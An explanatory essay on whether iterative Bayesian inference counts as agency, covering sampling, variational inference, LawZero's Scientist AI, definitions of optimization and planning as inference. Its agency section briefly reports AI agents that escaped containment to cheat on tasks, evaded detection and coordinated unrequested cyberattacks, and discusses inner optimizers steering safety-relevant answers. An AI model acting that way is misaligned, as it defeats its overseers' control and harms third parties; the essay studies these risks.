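# Does Iterative Bayesian Inference Count as Agency? Search over Hypotheses and Search over Actions

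## Posterior probabilities, iterative computation and the question of agency

Bayesian inference calculates how probable competing explanations are, given some evidence. A small problem takes a few lines of arithmetic, but for a large one a computer has to work towards the answer in steps, proposing explanations, scoring them and refining the result. This process looks a good deal like an AI agent's search for a plan. The resemblance matters in AI safety because some researchers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his organisation LawZero, want to build very capable systems that predict without pursuing goals. If step-by-step inference is already a form of agency, such systems may carry the risks their designers set out to avoid.

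### Three causes and one piece of evidence

Suppose a machine has stopped and a warning light is on. The fault has one of three causes, A, B or C. Records of past breakdowns, which take no account of the light, give A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1. These are the prior probabilities. The causes also differ in how often they turn the light on: A does so with probability 0.1, B with 0.6 and C with 0.3. The probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence actually observed is its likelihood. (The three likelihoods happen to add up to 1 here. They need not, since each describes the light under a different cause.)

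Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products. The results are the posterior probabilities, the probabilities of the hypotheses given the evidence.

| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

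The products add up to 0.22, the overall probability of seeing the light. B is now more probable than A because the light is much more likely under B, although A's higher prior still leaves it with almost a third of the probability.

A Bayesian makes further predictions about the machine by averaging over the possible causes, weighting each by its posterior probability. If a restart would damage the machine with probability 0.9 under A, 0.2 under B and 0.5 under C, the weighted average is 0.46. Someone who considered only B, the most probable cause, would estimate 0.2 and might restart the machine. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base part of their case for Bayesian methods on this difference in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that ordinary training lets a network assign all its probability to one of several explanations that fit the data equally well, and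 that an action may be harmful under an explanation the network has neglected.

### Reaching the posterior in steps

Sampling means drawing hypotheses so that each appears in proportion to its posterior probability. The Metropolis algorithm, an early Markov chain Monte Carlo method, holds one hypothesis at a time and proposes another at random. If the proposal has a higher product of prior and likelihood, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposal's product divided by the current hypothesis's. From B, a proposal to move to A succeeds with probability 0.07/0.12, or about 0.58; if it fails, the algorithm stays at B and counts B again. A proposal to move from A to B always succeeds. Over a long run, the visits settle at the posterior proportions, because moves between any two causes are then equally frequent in both directions. For A and B, 0.55 ×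 0.58 equals 0.32 × 1, up to rounding.

The procedure never uses the total of 0.22, because it cancels out of the ratio. This makes the method useful for large problems, where nobody can compute the total. The algorithm also has to accept less probable hypotheses some of the time. If it only moved to more probable ones, it would stay at B once it got there, as if B were certain.

Variational inference turns the same problem into an optimization. It picks a simple distribution *q* over the causes and adjusts it to raise the score

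L(*q*) = Σ *q*(*z*) log [ *p*(*z*) *p*(*x* | *z*) / *q*(*z*) ],

where *z* runs over the causes and *x* is the evidence. The score can never exceed the log probability of the evidence, here log 0.22, or −1.51 in natural logarithms. Putting all the weight on B leaves one term in the sum, log 0.12, or −2.12. The shortfall of 0.61 measures how far that choice lies from the posterior. Splitting the weight evenly between A and B brings the score up to −1.70, and only the posterior itself closes the gap. If the permitted family of distributions is too crude to contain the posterior, the procedure ends at the best member of the family, which may be badly overconfident.

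Three causes need none of this machinery, but hypotheses about the world combine many statements. Each yes-or-no statement that a question leaves open doubles the number of combinations, so forty of them give about a trillion. Bengio and colleagues point out that even asking whether it rained, given that the grass is wet, means considering every other kind of weather and whether someone ran the sprinklers. A neural network of fixed depth performs the same number of sequential operations for every query, easy or hard. It may do well where it has learned a good shortcut, but it can't give the most accurate answer to every query. The natural remedy is to let it produce an intermediate result, take that as input and continue. The 2025 paper proposes a component of this kind, which would spend a variable amount of time on explanations, arguments and proofs before giving a probability. This is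 an engineering argument, as the paper contains no theorem showing that a given depth must fail on a given class of questions, and a larger network would postpone the difficulty.

Developers can also do most of the computation for inference once, during training, so that each later query takes little. In this approach, called amortized inference, a network learns from many examples to give approximate posterior answers directly. Bengio and colleagues prefer it to Markov chain Monte Carlo, which can be slow when the chain seldom crosses the stretches of improbable hypotheses that separate good ones. They compare amortized inference to learning Go, a game whose rules fit on a page of code. Computing optimal play is infeasible, but a large network trained on games generated from those rules can play better than any human.

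Amortization does not remove the need to search for good hypotheses. The training procedure can score a theory only when it generates one, so it may miss a good theory altogether. The same authors compare the learner to a visually impaired climber trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. They also expect a trained network to benefit from further computation at run time, and they compare this to Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to look ahead through possible moves. The analogy concerns the use of extra computation to refine an answer, but because AlphaGo searched over actions, it also shows why a sceptic might doubt that inference and planning stay separate.

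### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is LawZero's design for a system that relies on this kind of inference and has no goals of its own. It is still in development, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAD 300 million for the next phase. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in the most detail, though largely as a list of requirements that an implementation would have to meet.

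The central component, the Predictor, takes a context and a statement, both in natural language, mathematics or code, and estimates the probability that the statement is true. It keeps no memory between queries. Its training objective must be zero when all its answers match the Bayesian posterior and positive otherwise. The training must also have consequence invariance, meaning that nothing in it depends on preferences over the effects of deployed predictions.

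The training data distinguish what people have said from what is known to be true. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat enters the data as a record that a certain source made the claim on a certain date. The claim's truth is treated as a latent variable, meaning that it is unobserved and the Predictor has to infer its probability. LawZero hopes the Predictor will then learn to explain human speech, including deceptive or self-interested speech, without learning to imitate it.

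The second part, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might help with a query, such as a possible cause or the sketch of a proof. It does not judge whether they are true. The Predictor supplies the probability of each latent statement and of the answer given that statement, and the system averages over several sets of proposals. For the stopped machine, the Explainer might offer only the statement "the cause is B". The Predictor would give this a probability of 0.55, with a 0.2 chance of damage if it is true and 0.78 if it is false, and the average is again 0.46. If the Predictor were exact, the choice of latent statements would make no difference. It matters because a real Predictor is approximate and judges some questions better than others. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the two parts the estimator and the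 generator. It holds only the estimator to a strict standard of neutrality, on the ground that a misleading argument does little harm if a neutral judge evaluates it.

Ordinary software, called the scaffold, surrounds both parts and controls what is released. It can use the Predictor as a guardrail by having it estimate how likely a given answer is to cause harm, then withholding the answer if the risk is too high.

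The Predictor's direct answer should agree with an average over latent statements, and results from current language models suggest how hard that is to achieve. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the quantities needed to calculate it. Some items were inspection logs with three possible faults, much like the example above. The average gap between the direct and calculated answers ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't). For scale, a system that answered 0.40 about the restart when its other answers implied 0.46 would have a gap of 0.26.

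The gaps nearly vanished on synthetic items that stated every number and so required only calculation. They grew when the model had to judge a chain of linked claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku when the evidence for the chain was only verbal. Stating the numbers did not always help. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the inconsistency that persisted when the question was reworded was larger on items that gave every probability. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. The result is only limited evidence against the Scientist AI, because the comparison rests on 90 items and none of these models had the kind of training LawZero proposes. It does count against the idea that extra steps by themselves bring a system closer to the posterior,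 since the effect of those steps depends on what training has rewarded.

### Three pillars of agency

LawZero's definition of agency starts from decision theory, where an agent is something that makes choices based on beliefs and preferences. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can display a weight, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred outcome. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from existing knowledge.

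The Scientist AI is meant to have great intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible. The 2025 paper claimed that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers at issue, so removing any one would deal with most of the ways humans might lose control. The later overview claims only that removing one "substantially reduces" the risk. On either version, extra steps of inference count as intelligence. LawZero's position requires that they can increase intelligence without also increasing affordances or goal-directedness.

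Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to identify. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a classifier that learns by maximizing likelihood has no preference, whereas one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. In the example of the three causes, doubling the weight on A changes the posterior from 0.32, 0.55 and 0.14 to 0.48, 0.41 and 0.10, making A the most probable. But a system that weighed the evidence properly and started with a prior of 0.82 for A would give the same figures. The output alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a preference from an unusual prior. That requires knowing how the figures were produced, which is why LawZero puts so much emphasis on the training process. Bengio and colleagues accordingly require a neutral prior in their 2026 paper, and their guarantees do not cover cases where someone has engineered the prior or the data to steer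 what happens after deployment.

### Two separate questions

Whether iterative inference counts as agency depends partly on the definitions used. The Metropolis algorithm has candidates, a score and a rule that favours high scores, which is enough to meet some definitions of search. It is barely an agent by LawZero's pillars, because its only output is a tally of causes and it has no preference about whether the machine starts again.

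The other question is whether iterative inference produces the dangers that make people fear agents. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post by Bengio, describes how some agents had, in the preceding months, escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated on cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. An older theoretical worry is that a capable agent will tend to preserve itself and acquire power whatever its goal, because both are useful for almost any goal. In all these cases the danger comes from selecting actions for their effects. The product of prior and likelihood has no term for the effects of an action, and scores a possible cause by how well it accounts for something already observed, such as a light that is on.

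Answering the first question therefore does not settle the second, because a sampler can qualify as a search and be harmless, while a Predictor that meets no definition of agency can still end up inside a dangerous system. Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 how this might happen if a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve some goal and a program carries out each reply. Their 2026 guarantees do not cover that use, but they do address possible trouble inside the Predictor. In the 2026 work, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an inner optimizer, a process within the trained network that searches for ways to achieve its own objective, might give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers on which safety depends.

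## What counts as search, and whether sampling does

Someone who distrusts a system like the Scientist AI can argue in three steps:

1. Iterative inference is search, since it proposes candidates and scores them.
2. Searching for candidates that score highly is optimization.
3. Optimization puts dangerous pressure on the world.

If all three premises hold, every extra step of inference makes the Predictor more dangerous, whatever its designers intend. Each premise is true in some sense. But the argument works only if "search" and "optimization" mean the same thing throughout, and AI safety researchers have used both words in several ways.

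### Five definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like for elements that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. This definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, not what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Learning algorithms and planners qualify, but image classifiers generally do not. The paper assumes that a system which searches will have coherent objectives, though it concedes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

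Demski (2019) replied in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimization" for two kinds of process, selection and control, and that this definition covers only selection. A selection process can produce any element of its search space and gets direct feedback on each one it tries. Earlier choices don't affect how good a later candidate is, and only the final output matters. A control process gets a single attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile steers by its sensors as it flies, each turn limits its later turns, and it can't fly other trajectories to compare them. To measure how well it did, an observer has to decide which trajectories it might have taken instead. Demski offers no formal definition of the distinction. The closest he comes is that selection works offline, where only the end result counts, and control works online, where every step counts. He gives evolution as a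 counterexample, because he considers it selection even though it runs online.

John Wentworth later proposed that the difference lies in where the candidates are. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. They can compare the rocks on a balance, one at a time, and discard the losers, which is search in the territory. They can also weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers. This is search in the map, and afterwards they still have to find the chosen rock in the pile. Making the map takes effort, but it can then be used for many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind when weighing the rocks.

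A definition can also depend only on behaviour, whatever the algorithm. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, and continues to do so when disturbed. Its simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the current estimate halfway through, the program still arrives at 1.414, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. A team of builders also qualifies, because they would rebuild a wall that someone removed overnight. A feed-forward network that identifies faces does not qualify. Neither does the bottle cap, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

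The last definition depends on when the computation happens. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, calls optimization direct if the system computes a new solution for each situation, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves. Amortized optimization does most of the computation during training, as amortized inference does. Millidge took both terms from Bayesian inference, and his mathematical example of direct optimization is variational inference on a single data point, which he formulates as minimizing the negative of the bound L(*q*).

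### Six cases

The table applies these definitions to four ways of doing inference and two systems that act. Demski discusses the missile and the chess program, and Millidge discusses the variational case. Most of the other entries extend the definitions to cases that their originators did not consider.

| Case | Internal search for high scorers? | Selection or control? | Map or territory? | Optimizing system? | Direct or amortized? |
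|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enumerating every hypothesis to get the posterior | No | Neither | Map | No | Fresh computation, but no optimum |
| Metropolis sampling | Doubtful | Some features of selection | Map | Yes for the tally, no for the current hypothesis | Fresh computation, but no optimum |
| Gradient ascent on a variational bound | Yes | Selection | Map | Yes | Direct |
| Search for the single most probable hypothesis | Yes | Selection | Map | Only if it works by repeated improvement | Direct |
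| Heat-seeking missile | No | Control | Territory | Yes, together with its target | Neither |
| Chess program | Yes | Selection inside control | Map, followed by moves in the territory | Yes, given a weaker opponent | Direct, often with amortized parts |

Enumeration is the procedure that gave 0.32, 0.55 and 0.14 for the three causes of the machine's fault. It scores every candidate but reports all the scores without selecting a candidate. It also isn't robust in Flint's sense, because overwriting one of the stored products would make the final answer wrong. Adding an instruction to report only the largest figure would make it a selection process. In Demski's view, search becomes checking every option and returning the best when evaluation takes almost no resources.

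Metropolis sampling is harder to classify. It favours high scores, but its output is the whole record of visits. A visit to A is not a failure to find B, since A should get about a third of the visits. If the tally of visits counts as the output, the sampler meets Demski's condition that only the final output matters, but it has not compared rival tallies and kept the best.

Flint's test gives different answers depending on which quantity we track. The current hypothesis keeps moving between A, B and C for as long as the program runs, but the shares in the tally settle wherever the chain starts. They also recover from tampering. If someone adds 1,000 false entries for C to the tally, C's share will be off by less than one percentage point, ignoring sampling noise, once the chain has added 100,000 genuine entries.

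Demski's model of a selection process is simulated annealing, which is usually the Metropolis algorithm with one change. The program raises each hypothesis's score to a power and increases the power as the run goes on. With a power of 1, the chain samples from the posterior and B gets 0.55 of the visits. With a power of 4, B gets 0.89, and with a power of 10 it gets more than 0.99. So a sampler gradually becomes a maximizer while the candidates, scores and loop stay the same. In a later exchange, Demski said that Bayesian updates can "sort of" be thought of as optimization, but that they are about proportional response and not really about maximizing anything.

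Variational inference is clearly optimization under every definition that could exclude it. It looks for the distribution *q* that maximizes a bound, which is the sum of the average log score of the causes under *q* and the entropy of *q*, a measure of how widely *q* spreads its weight. Putting all the weight on B gives the best average log score, −2.12 against −2.48 for the posterior. But a distribution that is certain of B has zero entropy, so its total is still −2.12, while the posterior's entropy of 0.97 brings its total to −1.51. The posterior therefore maximizes the bound, even though it keeps almost half its weight on causes other than the most probable one.

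This also weakens Millidge's contrast between his two types. He writes that with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the optimal solution, whereas an amortized one finds the Bayesian posterior over solutions. In variational inference with a flexible enough family of distributions, the optimal solution is the posterior. His distinction still separates computation at query time from computation in training, and the Scientist AI's proposed extra steps happen at query time. He describes chain-of-thought prompting, where a language model writes out intermediate steps, as a very basic kind of direct optimization. But a system can do a lot of computation at query time without looking for the best candidate.

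The premise that iterative inference is search therefore holds for some methods and fails, or nearly fails, for others. It would be odd to draw strong conclusions from this difference. Enumeration, a long run of Metropolis sampling and a perfect variational fit would all give a probability of 0.46 that a restart damages the machine. Someone given that figure can't tell which method produced it and has no reason to treat one as more dangerous than the others. The method matters when it makes errors, or if it would behave differently in a situation nobody has tested. Hubinger and colleagues care about internal structure because of this second possibility. They expect a system that computes its behaviour from an objective to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar conditions.

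### Where the definitions disagree

The definitions differ most clearly in how they classify a guided missile and a program that searches for the most probable hypothesis. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, a program that searches for the most likely cause of a warning light is an optimizer, but a missile that steers by fixed formulae is not. Classifying the two by the harm they can do would reverse this result. Demski points out that, under this definition, the missile would still not be an optimizer if it had a simple model of the world and a representation of its target, as long as it did no searching. He thinks systems start to look agent-like somewhere before the point at which they contain a search.

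One of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied in the comments that he had favoured the selection view because a selector's behaviour in new circumstances is easier to specify. Given a very different input, a selector will still choose something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. He had little confidence in this argument. He also granted that the harm comes from the behaviour and that a purely behavioural definition would be useful, but he and his co-authors hadn't been able to find one. Demski agreed with most of this, but added that if developers found a way to prevent learned search, perhaps by penalizing the computation it uses, a missile-like controller might escape the penalty because it uses very little computation for search.

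A different commenter, who knew control engineering, thought Demski had the relation between search and control backwards. Demski's post had described control as what remains when evaluating options becomes too demanding for search. The commenter argued that people search only when they cannot work out the answer. Nobody needs to try out heating schedules to bring a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F, because the best policy is plainly to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough. Demski answered that search works best when the model is very good, as in chess, where the rules are fully known. He also said that search and control often contain each other. A chess program uses search to solve a control problem, and a good search algorithm uses something like control to decide which candidate to look at next.

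The premise that searching for high scorers is optimization is true by definition if optimization means what Hubinger and colleagues mean by it, at least for methods that look for the best candidate. But that sense of the word implies nothing about the world outside the computer. Under Demski's post, one reader suggested that internal search was a special case of the kind of optimization Flint describes. Another objected that a search always takes place within some model, perhaps an implicit one, and that if the model is wrong, the search may optimize nothing in the environment. The first reader replied that the search at least pushes the computer's own memory towards a particular state. The program that finds the square root of two does that too, so calling a search optimization on that basis implies very little about it.

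Measuring the amount of optimization doesn't fix the argument. Hubinger and colleagues measure it in bits, each of which halves the space of possibilities. Forty statements that could each be true or false have about a trillion combinations. If all of them start out equally probable and the evidence rules out all but one, the inference has supplied forty bits. That is as many as a planner supplies by picking one course of action out of a trillion, even though the inference narrowed only somebody's beliefs.

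Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, uses "optimization" broadly. It holds that not all optimization is dangerous, and that agents are a special type that seems especially dangerous. On this usage, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is also optimizing. *Defining optimization*, from the same website, notes that most attempts at a definition include any system with an attractor, a state towards which nearby states evolve, however uninteresting the system is. Definitions broad enough to cover all forms of iterative inference also cover the ball, so a definition with some connection to danger would need to require more. In a 2020 exchange, Demski said that he used to reserve "agent" for something that was both a searcher and a controller, using an internal search to accomplish a task in its environment. He thought this might be too restrictive. He added that a question-answering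 system with no concern at all for the consequences of its answers did not feel to him much like a controller, even if it was misaligned.

Neither the Metropolis sampler nor the search for the most probable cause meets that standard, because neither controls anything. The premise that optimization puts dangerous pressure on the world requires "optimization" to mean steering, but the premise before it establishes only a search for high scores. To keep the argument, one has to show that a search over hypotheses leads to steering, which doesn't follow from the definitions alone.

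### Pressure on a faulty scorer

Inference exerts one kind of pressure without steering anything. Any process that favours high scores also favours candidates that are scored too highly by mistake, and how strongly it does so depends on whether it maximizes or samples.

A perfect scorer would give 1,000 equally bad hypotheses identical scores. If the actual scorer makes independent, normally distributed errors in the log score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 nats, the highest of the 1,000 errors will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, or 6.5 nats. A nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the score itself, so a search for the most probable hypothesis will return one that looks roughly 650 times better than it is.

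A sampler draws each hypothesis in proportion to its score, so it matters how much errors inflate the total score. On average they inflate it by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. For σ = 2, this is about 7.4. The factor is greater than 1 because overestimates and underestimates of the same size don't cancel out. For example, an error of +2 nats multiplies a score by 7.4 and an error of −2 nats divides it by 7.4, and these two factors average 3.8.

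With a million equally bad hypotheses instead of a thousand, the top one scores about 9.7 nats too high and looks nearly 17,000 times better than it is, while the average inflation is still a factor of 7.4. Extra candidates therefore make a maximizer's error worse but don't change a sampler's inflation, provided they divide up the same prior probability and don't add to it.

Sampling is less affected by the scorer's errors, but they still distort it. About half of the inflated total comes from the roughly 23 hypotheses in the thousand whose log scores are more than 4 nats too high. The single most overrated hypothesis gets about a tenth of the draws, when it should get one in a thousand. The distortion also depends on the size of the errors. If their standard deviation were 4 instead of 2, the average inflation would be about 3,000.

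Sampling doesn't always do better, either. Suppose there is also a good hypothesis, which the scorer scores correctly at 9,000 times the correct score of each bad one. Its posterior probability should be 0.90. The sampler gives it only about 0.55, because the bad hypotheses now have 7.4 times the weight they should, whereas a maximizer will almost always pick it. If the good hypothesis is only 300 times better than each bad one, its posterior probability should be 0.23. The sampler gives it about 0.04, and the maximizer returns a bad hypothesis about nine times in ten. But the sampler spreads its weight over hundreds of candidates, which a user can recognize as uncertainty, while the maximizer returns a single hypothesis with no sign that it is doubtful.

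Nothing in this example acts or has a preference about outcomes, and a spreadsheet that sorts hypotheses by a noisy score would have the same problem. The hazard is still real, and it could arise in the Scientist AI when the Predictor judges the Explainer's proposals. Averaging over several sets of proposals is closer to sampling. But if the surrounding software generated a thousand arguments and kept the one the Predictor rated most probable, this maximization would favour arguments that the Predictor overrates. Fornasiere and colleagues rely on a neutral judge to limit the harm from misleading arguments. The scorer in the example is neutral, in that its errors favour no particular hypothesis, but it still ranks a badly overrated one first, so the judge must also be accurate enough for the number of arguments it compares.

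## Scoring by likelihood and scoring by outcomes

Bayesian inference can account for the effects of actions if we add a term for them. A program that conditions on evidence can also condition on the statement that a task succeeded, and its answer will then favour actions that lead to success. This challenges the main reason for distinguishing inference from planning, which is that Bayes' rule by itself ignores the effects of actions. The challenge is more serious than one based on loose definitions of search, because it comes with a mathematical derivation.

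### Conditioning on success

Hagai Attias described planning as probabilistic inference in 2003, and *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the idea step by step. Levine sets aside the conventional view that finding a plan and inferring a probability are fundamentally different problems, even when the plan relies on a probabilistic model.

He starts with a model of the world. At each step *t* the world is in a state *s*ₜ, the system takes an action *a*ₜ, and the model gives the probability *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) of each possible next state. A separate reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) represents preferences by giving each action in each state a number.

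Levine then adds a fictitious observation. *O*ₜ is a yes-or-no variable that means, roughly, "step *t* went well", and its probability is

*p*(*O*ₜ = 1 | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = exp(*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)).

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward meets this restriction without changing how the actions compare.

The next step is to apply Bayes' rule as though someone had observed success at every step. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is

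*p*(trajectory | success) ∝ *p*(*s*₁) Πₜ *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) × exp(Σₜ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)).

Everything before the multiplication sign acts as the prior, and the exponential acts as the likelihood. If each action has only one possible result, the prior is the same for every trajectory that can happen, so the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest total reward. Finding the most probable explanation of success is then the same problem as finding the best plan.

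A system usually needs a policy, a rule for how to act in each state, and Levine derives one by working backwards from the last step. There, the probability of success after each action is exp(*r*), and averaging over the actions gives the probability of success from each state. One step earlier, the program averages these state probabilities over the possible next states and multiplies by the current step's probability of success. It continues this way back to the first step. Bayes' rule then converts the results into probabilities for the actions. The logarithms of these quantities are "soft" versions of the value functions used in reinforcement learning, which estimate how much reward a state or an action will lead to. They are called soft because the calculation averages exponentials over actions instead of taking the maximum, as an ordinary planner would.

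The same Metropolis sampler that found the cause of the warning light could sample trajectories if it received exp(total reward) in place of a likelihood. Likelihoods can also be turned into rewards. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that perception can be treated as a decision problem in which the utility of a hypothesis is the logarithm of its likelihood. For the machine's three possible faults, those utilities would be −2.30, −0.51 and −1.20. Every likelihood is the exponential of some reward, so the formula alone isn't enough to tell whether a program is explaining or planning.

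### A sound inference and a bad plan

However, the posterior given success can be a poor guide to action. Suppose a system can move to S1 or S2, and each offers ten follow-up actions. In S1, one follow-up gives a reward of 2 and the other nine give none. In S2, all ten give a reward of 1. A planner moves to S1 and takes the follow-up with the reward of 2.

To condition on success, we subtract 2 from every reward so that the best follow-up succeeds with probability 1. A follow-up with a reward of 1 then succeeds with probability 0.368, and one with a reward of 0 succeeds with probability 0.135. If the program averages over follow-ups, the probability of success is 0.222 from S1 and 0.368 from S2. The posterior probability of having moved to S1 is therefore 0.222/0.590, or 0.38.

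This inference is correct. If someone acts at random and succeeds, they probably went to S2, because most random choices in S1 lead nowhere. The planner answers a different question, because its calculation assumes that it will choose the second move itself. A system that sampled both moves from the posterior would earn 0.96 on average, compared with 0.60 for acting at random, so conditioning on success does steer towards reward. However, 0.96 is less than half of what the planner earns.

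Multiplying all the rewards in the example by a large enough number concentrates the posterior on S1. The posterior starts to favour S1 once the multiplier passes 2.2, and at 5 it gives S1 a probability of 0.94. Levine describes the same adjustment as a temperature, and notes that the solution approaches ordinary optimal control as the temperature falls to zero.

### The missing action entropy

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, explain exactly where the planner and the posterior part company. In variational inference, the bound L(*q*) was an average log score plus the entropy of *q*. They write planning in the same form. Here *q* is a distribution over whole trajectories, *x* stands for states, and the quantity to maximize is

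*F*(*q*) = (1/λ) [ −*E*(*q*) + *H*(*q*) ].

The energy term *E* is given by

−*E*(*q*) = average under *q* of { log *P*(*x*₁) + Σₜ [ log *P*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + λ*R*ₜ ] },

where *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and λ is a positive number that sets the attitude to risk. The term −*E* is high when *q* favours trajectories that are both probable and well rewarded. Four kinds of computation share it and differ only in the entropy term *H*(*q*):

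- Marginal inference, which gives the ordinary posterior: *H*(*x*₁) + Σₜ *H*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ | *x*ₜ)
- Planning, which gives the best policy: *H*(*x*₁) + Σₜ *H*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *a*ₜ, *x*ₜ)
- Marginal MAP, which gives the best fixed sequence of actions: *H*(*x*₁) + Σₜ [ *H*(*x*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ | *x*ₜ) − *H*(*a*ₜ) ]
- MAP, which gives the single most probable trajectory: 0

MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", and it is the kind of inference that Attias used.

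The entropy of the next state and the action together equals the entropy of the action plus the entropy of the next state given that action. Planning therefore drops the action entropy, *H*(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ), from marginal inference at every step. Marginal inference counts every way in which things could have gone well, so a state with many acceptable actions scores highly, while planning ignores alternatives the planner won't use. Planning keeps the entropy of the next state because the planner can't control chance outcomes. In the proof, the action entropy disappears because the planner can choose its policy, and the policy that matches *q* contributes a term that cancels it.

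The S1 example shows how much the action entropy term matters. With λ set to 1, S2 scores 3.30, with 1.00 from average reward and 2.30 from action entropy. S1 scores at most 2.80, with about 0.90 from reward and 1.89 from entropy. Without the action entropy term, S1 scores higher, with 2 to S2's 1.

This result makes it hard to argue either that inference and planning are sharply separate or that they are the same. Planning belongs to the same family of optimization problems as inference, and the usual techniques for approximate inference carry over to it. But the solution to the planning problem is not in general the posterior given success, so planning can't be reduced to applying Bayes' rule to a fictitious observation. In a world without chance, however, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that MAP, marginal MAP and planning all reach the same optimum.

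### Luck treated as choice

Chance causes a separate problem. Suppose a system can take a sure reward of 1 or enter a lottery that gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The lottery's expected reward is 0.6, so a planner that maximizes expected reward takes the sure reward. Conditioning on success gives the sure reward a weight of *e*, or 2.72, and the lottery a weight of 0.2*e*³ + 0.8, or 4.82. The lottery's posterior probability is 0.64.

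Here too the inference is sound. If someone entered the lottery and did well, they were probably lucky, so the posterior probability of a payout rises from 0.20 to 0.83. But a system that acts on this posterior behaves as if entering the lottery also improved the odds. Levine attributes this to conditioning, which changes the probabilities of chance events along with those of actions. The resulting system acts as if it had some control over the world's dynamics that it doesn't have, and may take a very risky action as long as there is some chance of a large reward.

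Multiplying the rewards, which helped in the S1 example, makes this worse. With all rewards multiplied by 5, the lottery's posterior probability exceeds 0.999. Conditioning favours the sure payment only if the multiplier is below about 0.45, and favours S1 only if it is above 2.2, so no single multiplier gives the right preference in both examples.

Removing the action entropy doesn't solve this problem. With λ at 1, the planning formula also picks the lottery, because it maximizes the average of exp(reward) rather than the average reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use λ to correct this. Their planner switches to the sure payment when λ falls below about 0.45, and it maximizes the average reward in the limit as λ approaches zero.

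Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed, so that the program can adjust the probabilities of actions but not those of chance events. It then maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, and the lottery's probability falls to 0.40. Levine acknowledges that this is less convenient than writing down a model and conditioning on it, but he shows that it is still variational inference with a restricted *q*. The restriction depends on which variables the system controls, and ordinary conditioning doesn't use that information.

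### Tests on planning problems

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested these differences with a method called value belief propagation, which approximates the planning version of inference when there are too many states to list. They generated 5,000 problems small enough to compute the exact answer for each kind of inference. The problems had four time steps and a single all-or-nothing reward at the end, and varied in how random their outcomes were. When outcomes were highly random, the approximate planner chose better actions than exact versions of the other kinds of inference. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than the approximate planner, as expected from the theory.

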